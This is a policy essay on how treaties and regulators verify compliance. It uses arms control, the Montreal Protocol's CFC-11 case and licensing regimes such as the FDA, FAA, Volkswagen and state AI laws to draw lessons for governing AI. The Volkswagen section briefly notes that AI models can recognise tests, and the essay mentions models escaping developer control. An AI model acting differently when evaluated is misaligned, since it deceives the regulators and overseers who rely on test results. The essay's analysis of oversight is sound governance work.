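The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. American negotiators first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

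The second round of talks produced a narrower plan. Inspectors would watch a missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership also came to see inspections as less risky, because it decided that its generals resisted them mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. The sensor made inspections safer, but the treaty also required the Soviet government to be willing to overrule its armed forces.

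START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other sent inspectors to check. Baker notes that the inspections mostly involved simple measurement. New START continued this approach until 2023, when Russia, a year after invading Ukraine, suspended its part in the transparency process even though the measuring equipment still worked.

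### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that the INF negotiators faced the main obstacle to arms control in general. A deal needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but the same monitoring may help the other side win a war. If no level of monitoring can detect cheating without giving away too much military advantage, the two sides will not make a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

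Their other cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections such limits would have required, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces. It had reason to fear for his safety, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

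Part of their mathematical model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a state will keep to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt, S is the value of the deal, which a cheat would lose, G is the gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses S if it is caught or if it succeeds, since a new weapon soon becomes known.

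Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 2. If the weapon is worth 50, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If it is worth 100, the chance of detection must be 78%. Above 120, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the one-in-ten chance of success is worth more than everything the cheater could lose.

War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. An AI race might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly, which would leave much less reason for restraint. If governments believe this, better monitoring will not be enough. They would also have to raise the value of the deal or the penalty for cheating.

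Other scholars, including the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because no safe form of monitoring satisfies the hawks on both sides. Their reply works fairly well for missiles but less well for nuclear testing in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was ready to accept American seismic stations and the White House turned them down. A seismometer reveals little beyond the size and location of an explosion, so the risk to military secrets can't explain the refusal.

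### What this implies for AI

A data centre is harder to monitor than a missile silo because satellites can't see what its chips are doing. Inspectors inside may come near model weights, which a thief could use immediately, whereas a country that stole missile plans would still need years to build the missiles. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also expose secrets, is therefore more severe for AI than it was for the INF Treaty.

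The sealed environment in Cankaya's design is meant to do the same job as the sensor at the factory gate. If it works, rival governments could make agreements they would not accept today. The claim that limits on AI depend on technical enforcement is strongest for states that don't trust each other and have secrets in the same building as the evidence.

Institutions can also reduce the exposure. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that countries' declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, are confidential. Krawec thinks AI developers might list their hardware on similar terms, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because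 no international body has the power to require the lists.

The agency's older inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite being inspected. Governments then gave the inspectors much stronger powers. Baker argues that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can extend quickly. Baker also thinks that the problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no harder than those arms control has already overcome, provided that inspectors have methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price. This judgement covers only large training runs on specialised chips. It also dates from 2023, more than three years before Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

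*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a good objection to treaties that limit what a model can do, but it matters less for rules on compute, since chips and electricity are physical. The yield dispute also shows that physical measurements can be contested for years when the two sides have not agreed how to interpret them.

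The same dispute could arise over power meters. To estimate computing work from electricity use, an inspector needs to know how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which varies between chips just as the seismic constants vary between test sites. If a Chinese chip performed half as many operations per kilowatt-hour as the American chip used for calibration, an honest data centre would appear to be doing twice the work it had declared. The two governments could prevent this by measuring each other's chips before they sign an agreement, instead of waiting for ratification to exchange data.

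## Environmental treaties, and treaties without verification

Nuclear arms negotiators spent years arguing about how to verify limits before accepting them. Other treaties took effect with weaker verification or none, and some have worked well. Signing a treaty doesn't guarantee that a government will obey it, though governments can comply without being checked. Nearly every country belongs to both the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists found a hidden breach of the Montreal Protocol that had begun about five years earlier, while the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale for well over a decade before outsiders could prove it.

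### Reports, trade and money under the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol first froze production and consumption at 1986 levels, and later amendments ended production by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's scientific panel.

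The treaty does not limit emissions, which would be hard to count across millions of refrigerators. Each government instead reports its production and trade every year, and the treaty defines consumption from those figures:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 10,000 tonnes of a regulated chemical, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 has consumed 7,000. Officials need records only from factories and ports, and one country's exports should match another's imports. An undeclared factory that sells domestically appears in neither set of records.

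Trade rules gave governments a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. In November 2026 the members set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, more than half of it new money, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

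The same system now covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and are powerful greenhouse gases. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), but that finding is only as reliable as the reports governments submit. The ozone layer is too variable to be much of a check. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992 (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, even though long-term recovery remained on track (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

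### Working back from air samples

Scientists could check the reports on CFCs because they had been measuring these gases in the air since the 1970s. Two networks make most of the measurements, one run by NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and the other by AGAGE, an international research programme. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, lasts for about 50 years and spreads around the whole planet, so a station in Hawaii or Antarctica can help detect emissions from a country that does not allow inspections.

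By 2006 countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. The concentration in the air had been falling steadily, but Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. To turn that into tonnes, they used the fact that the amount in the air changes by whatever people emit minus whatever sunlight destroys:

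emissions = amount destroyed in a year − yearly fall in the amount in the air

The amount destroyed is roughly the total in the air divided by the gas's lifetime, for which they used 57.5 years. One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 across the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,700 tonnes. A simplified version of the calculation, which treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box, looks like this:

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
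|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 246 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Yearly fall in concentration | 2.1 ppt | 1.1 ppt |
| Destroyed each year | 106,000 tonnes | 99,000 tonnes |
| Yearly fall in the amount in the air | 52,000 tonnes | 27,000 tonnes |
| Emissions | 54,000 tonnes | 72,000 tonnes |

Montzka and colleagues modelled the atmosphere as several boxes and also estimated 54,000 tonnes a year for the earlier period. Their estimate for 2014 to 2016 was 67,000, which is 13,000 higher, give or take 5,000.

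The lifetime is one of the less certain inputs. With a lifetime of 52 years, the two figures in the table become 65,000 and 82,000 tonnes, but the rise between them hardly changes. Poor calibration matters much less for detecting a change than for comparing a reading with a fixed limit, as American officials did with Soviet nuclear tests.

Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Old foam and cooling equipment still hold more than a million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaks out slowly, but the leak rate would have had to double over 15 years to account for the measurements. Changes in air circulation were a more plausible cause, and simulations suggested that they might explain up to half of the rise. But circulation alone could not explain why the northern hemisphere's excess of CFC-11 over the southern had grown, as it does when northern sources emit more. At the Mauna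 Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases arriving from eastern Asia. The team concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

### Tracing the source to eastern China

Remote stations can measure how much the world emits, but finding the source requires stations close to it. Air passing over a factory picks up its emissions, which a station downwind records as a short spike. Researchers use weather data to calculate where the air had been on the preceding days. They start with a rough map of emissions, calculate the spikes those emissions would have caused, and adjust the map until the calculated spikes fit the measured ones.

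In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced emissions using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, as the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that this increase accounts for 60% of the global rise, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 100%.

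Nobody has located the remaining sources. A monitoring station can usually locate sources only within about 1,000 kilometres, so South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia are out of range. Eastern China had two good stations downwind, but an illegal factory in a region without one might still be undetected.

The air samples also could not show which industry was responsible. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for producers (HVAC&R News, *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*).

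Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by an estimated 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in one year, to about their 2008–2012 level, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka et al., 2021). Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The Montzka paper attributes the global drop to tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing makes this plausible, though Chinese inspectors had found far less production than the air samples implied.

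CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, called the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty. It might be better described as the first large hidden violation, since Russia had openly missed the 1996 deadline and made CFCs until 2000. The suspected culprits were companies breaking Chinese law, so once outsiders had exposed them, the Chinese government had a reason to act that a government running its own secret programme would not have had.

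### What the air samples missed

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the first paper reporting the rise came out in May 2018. Ozone depletion is slow, so a five-year delay does limited damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. But the treaty bans production, and most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam that will leak for decades. The 2021 Montzka paper estimates hidden production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, so the detected emissions were only part of the breach.

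A legal exemption may do more harm than the cheating did. The treaty excludes chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% of them escapes, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They project that about 3.6% will escape. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the study says this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Monitoring can reveal such a gap, but closing it requires a change in the rules. Similarly, inspecting training compute will not catch a distilled model that the threshold does not cover.

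Monitoring can also clear a country of suspicion. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) uses air measurements as evidence that China had phased out a related chemical. Even so, at a meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on stronger licensing and measures against illegal trade. They also discussed a continuing gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, another greenhouse gas.

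### Shared measurement before binding cuts

European governments built a common system for monitoring air pollution before they argued about cuts. Scandinavian scientists had linked acid rain to sulphur from chimneys in other countries, whose governments were reluctant to pay for cleaner power stations on a neighbour's word. In 1977 European countries set up EMEP, a shared programme to measure air pollution that crosses borders. Two years later they signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no numerical targets for cutting emissions.

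EMEP combines governments' emissions reports with measurements of air and rain from stations that follow common methods. It then uses weather models to estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. If 100,000 tonnes fall on a country each year and only 10,000 come from its own chimneys, halving its own emissions would reduce the total by only 5%. It needs its neighbours to act, and the estimates show which ones.

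The first binding cuts came in 1985, when 21 countries agreed to reduce sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. All of them met the target, but that is weak evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour. France was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, and West Germany had changed its policy in 1982 after public alarm about dying forests. Britain refused to sign, although measurements showed that it was a large source of the sulphur reaching Norway.

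In 1994 Britain accepted an 80% cut by 2010 under a new agreement. The agreement set a different target for each country, based partly on where its pollution fell and how much acid the land there could absorb. Negotiators could not have calculated those targets without EMEP's data, whereas a flat 30% cut needed little more than national fuel records. This fits the version of the claim about AI in which more precise limits need better measurement.

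### A weapons ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and a country can quickly grow a small sample into a large stock. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

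The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed much of the truth. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the outbreak in 1992. Researchers later plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

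The Soviet state kept the programme hidden for about 15 years. It controlled what its scientists could publish, whom they could meet and whether they could leave.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added visits, investigations and declarations of relevant sites. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman describe a dilemma in which checks strong enough to work may expose too much. The dilemma was worse here because American officials doubted that even intrusive checks would work. Supporters of the protocol thought that imperfect checks would still make cheating riskier and more expensive.

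The convention has still achieved something. Nearly 190 countries belong to it, none openly claims a right to biological weapons, and many have made it a crime for their citizens to produce them. Several countries destroyed their stocks. It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the treaty, since the weapons are also unreliable and can harm the side that uses them.

### When treaties can do without monitoring

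Many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor anything, as Dai (2002) points out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, although a common theory holds that international institutions help governments cooperate by monitoring compliance. Dai explains the variety of monitoring arrangements with two factors: whether the people harmed by a breach want the same thing as their government, and whether they can easily detect the breach.

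If a country breaches a trade agreement by imposing an illegal tariff, foreign exporters notice at once because they lose sales, and their own governments usually want to take up the complaint. Torture victims also know about the breach, but their own government is often responsible, so outsiders depend on testimony from victims and campaign groups. With CFC-11, the people at risk from a thinner ozone layer could not notice emissions from a factory in Shandong, so someone had to measure the air.

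Treaties also need less checking when cheating brings little benefit. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's condition, a deal needed a 22% chance of detection when the forbidden weapon was worth 50. If the other numbers stay the same, a state will keep the deal without monitoring when the weapon is worth 30 or less. American officials seem to have valued germ weapons at around that level in 1969, while the Soviet leadership evidently valued them more.

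Domestic pressure can also take the place of inspectors. A treaty with no enforcement powers gives campaigners, courts and opposition parties a standard to hold their government to, and a programme like EMEP gives them data. This works only where those groups can speak freely.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The condition that cheating brings little gain is the least likely to hold for a pause between the United States and China, because both governments may believe that the leader in AI would have a lasting advantage. Narrow promises meet it more easily. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, but neither side has much to gain from handing that decision to a machine. Agreements to report accidents or share testing methods might work the same way.

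Other parties are more likely to notice a breach of a rule on deployment than a breach of a rule on training. Customers and competitors can see when a company releases a model, and a firm that an AI agent has hacked has reason to complain, so all of them could help monitor rules on deployment. Secret training harms nobody until someone uses the model, and it releases nothing into the air that a distant station could measure. The closest equivalent to a global air sample is an inventory of chips, which can show that some are missing but not what anyone has done with them.

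Domestic pressure is already visible in the United States, where more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July statement. Chinese researchers and journalists have much less freedom to expose their government. A treaty that relied on domestic pressure would therefore bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, and opponents in the Senate would be right to say so.

Violations of a limit on AI would also need to be detected much faster. Companies now replace their best models within months, so a violation that took five years to detect, as the CFC-11 emissions did, would probably be discovered long after the model had been built, used and replaced. Late evidence could still help a government that wants to keep a limit and needs to know which of its own companies are breaking it, as China did in 2018, but it would do little if the government itself were cheating.

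## Enforcing AI licences through institutions

A government has much more power over companies on its own territory than over a rival state. It can ban an activity, demand documents, question staff under oath and jail people who lie to it. Regulators use these powers to license medicines, aircraft, banks and nuclear reactors. Because a company that needs a licence has to satisfy the regulator before it acts, the regulator doesn't need an instrument that detects every danger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the way companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

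### Refusing permission without knowing the danger

Thalidomide is a good example of what a default ban can achieve. From 1938, American companies had to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She later asked about reports of nerve damage in patients.

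Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, had no test for harm to a foetus. Doctors linked the drug to birth defects only in late 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children worldwide, of whom the FDA counted 17 in the United States. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed without approval. An AI licence required only for release would leave a similar gap, because a company could use a model internally before applying.

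An AI licence could apply to the purchase and installation of hardware, the training of a model, or its deployment, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Public deployment is the easiest to police, and the US government has already blocked releases even though it has no licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration approved a broad launch in July.

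The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that they amount to licensing in all but name. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had served in the Trump administration, reached the same conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The episode supports the case for institutions, since officials stopped two leading companies within weeks without an agreed scale of danger. It also shows the risks of licensing. A published standard would limit the regulator as well as the companies, but the administration did not publish its framework. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested.

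### Named officers and liability

A licence usually depends on statements the company makes about itself, and the law can make a particular person responsible for each one. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully can bring up to 20.

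Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each part of their business. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. They needed emails and testimony to prove the case, but no new technology. An AI law could likewise require a company officer to certify that the company had declared every computing cluster it used. Prosecutors would still need evidence that the officer knew the statement was false.

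In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a liability bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general sue if they failed. Because liability applies after harm has occurred, courts would not have had to measure a model's dangers in advance.

Liability deters a company less as the possible harm grows beyond what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth as much. Liability alone would give it far too little reason to be careful.

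### Inspectors and delegated checks

American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, with access to the control room and records. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the cooling water.

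NRC staff had drafted an order the previous autumn to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. The owner had also misled the NRC about how well it had examined the lid, and later agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case. The resident inspectors worked in the building where rust had been clogging air filters for months, but nobody looked under the deposits in time.

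Bank examiners have a similar record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Better measurement would have added little, because the examiners already knew about the bank's weaknesses.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies. It points out that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. Anthropic has already accepted something like this by committing to embedded evaluators. An on-site evaluator can see whether staff follow the company's written procedures, but can't tell what thousands of chips are computing by watching them.

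Regulators with too few experts often let the companies they regulate do part of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. In its original safety analysis, Boeing stated that MCAS would move that part by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and The Seattle Times reported that FAA engineers were still relying on the lower figure. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor, and the FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in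 Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had measured the dangerous number correctly, but it did not reach the officials who needed it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the regulator said they had perceived undue pressure. Better instruments would not have removed that pressure. An AI developer that runs its own capability tests for a regulator would put its staff in the same position.

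### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars had valid certificates and passed the official test. American rules limited nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, to 0.07 grams per mile, and regulators checked this in a laboratory with the car's wheels turning on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. These were the results:

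| Car | Multiple of the legal limit on the road | Approximate emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | 1 to 2.5 grams per mile |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | 0.35 to 1.4 grams per mile |
| BMW X5 | Mostly at or below 1 | Mostly 0.07 grams per mile or less |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. Their software detected the test from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The researchers had not been looking for cheating. They published their results in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem.

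The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator then used their licensing power, saying they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted the deception, which affected about 480,000 cars in the EPA's first notice and some 11 million worldwide. The scandal has since cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Road tests had found a discrepancy that certification had missed for about six years, but the test results alone did not bring an admission. The regulators' power to refuse new certificates forced one.

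AI models that recognise tests pose the same problem, so a regulator would want evidence from ordinary use as well as scheduled evaluations. Outsiders could buy a Volkswagen and test it on the road. They can also test a public chatbot in ordinary use, but not a model a company keeps for its own researchers.

### Covering companies by what they spend

All these tools need a rule about whom they cover, and a compute threshold suits some of them poorly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes covering companies instead of models. Its sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

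Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve medicines one by one, because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through its maker's later actions, but they supervise whole banks because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking because some dangers don't belong to any single model. A spy might steal a training method, a hostile employee might sabotage safety systems, or dozens of small models might do together what none could do alone.

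A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would create a worse problem, since a company could stay outside the law by not testing for them. A trigger based on spending removes that incentive. It also avoids the question of when an altered model counts as a new one, which any rule about new models raises. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any of its models, and would report major decisions in between. Its duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants face.

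A company might split itself up to keep each part below the rule's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms they expect the rule to cover. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that, if dangerous capabilities became cheap, a company well behind the leaders could cause great harm without being covered.

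At the rental price used earlier, a company spending $900 million could afford six training runs of 10^26 operations and still fall below the spending threshold. The threshold therefore works only if frontier training stays expensive. It is still the easiest of the proposed triggers to check, because accountants already audit company spending. Someone would have to decide which projects count as advanced AI, but that decision would seldom change whether the rule applied to a company spending several billion dollars.

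State laws already use a partial version, because their heaviest duties apply to companies that have both more than $500 million in annual revenue and a large training run. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

### AI laws as enforcement systems

Three American states now regulate frontier developers directly:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
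|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none requires a licence. The states' attorneys general enforce the laws, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits. A $3 million fine equals about 40 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, so publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

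Illinois goes furthest, requiring audits of developers from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets rules on auditors' competence, screens them for conflicts of interest and requires them to publish reports. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. If the developer promised a biology test before each release, the auditor can look for the test records. But checking a promise to hold back any model above a certain level of danger also requires the auditor to judge whether the test measured that level properly.

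The framework itself may be weak, in which case even a perfect audit can enforce only weak commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

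Incident reporting depends on people being willing to admit mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, and the system has collected more than 2 million reports. NASA can't punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. Under the AI laws, companies report to the state, which can also fine them, so they may interpret "incident" narrowly. Illinois requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a mandatory reporting system for deployed AI and argues that frontier AI is "security-critical"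 in the same way as nuclear power and aviation.

China comes closer to requiring permission. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of 2024 the agency had accepted 302 services. Under a technical standard published that year, companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, ask the model 1,000 of them at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Many of the risks concern political content. The system enforces a limit on deployment with an inexpensive and fairly crude test. However, the rules exempt organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the public, so a company could train a far more dangerous model than any the agency has accepted and never file it.

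The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would put most of the burden on the government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

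Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that judges would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Under such a rule, Kelsey would have had to prove in 1960 that thalidomide posed a danger nobody yet knew about. As with limits on capability scores, much depends on who has the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a different plan, modelled on aviation, that Anthropic published in June. Under that plan, the government could have blocked or reversed the release of models that failed tests.

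The October draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest, least demanding checks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling a security paid for its rating. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim finds some parts of Anthropic's draft stronger, including those on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section overriding state laws.

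Another possibility is an industry body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Under a design that Lawfare published in July 2026, the law would require members to obey the body's rules, and members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government department could. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns that AI inspections would produce information that matters to national security, which FINRA's inspections never have.

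### Whistleblowers and interviews

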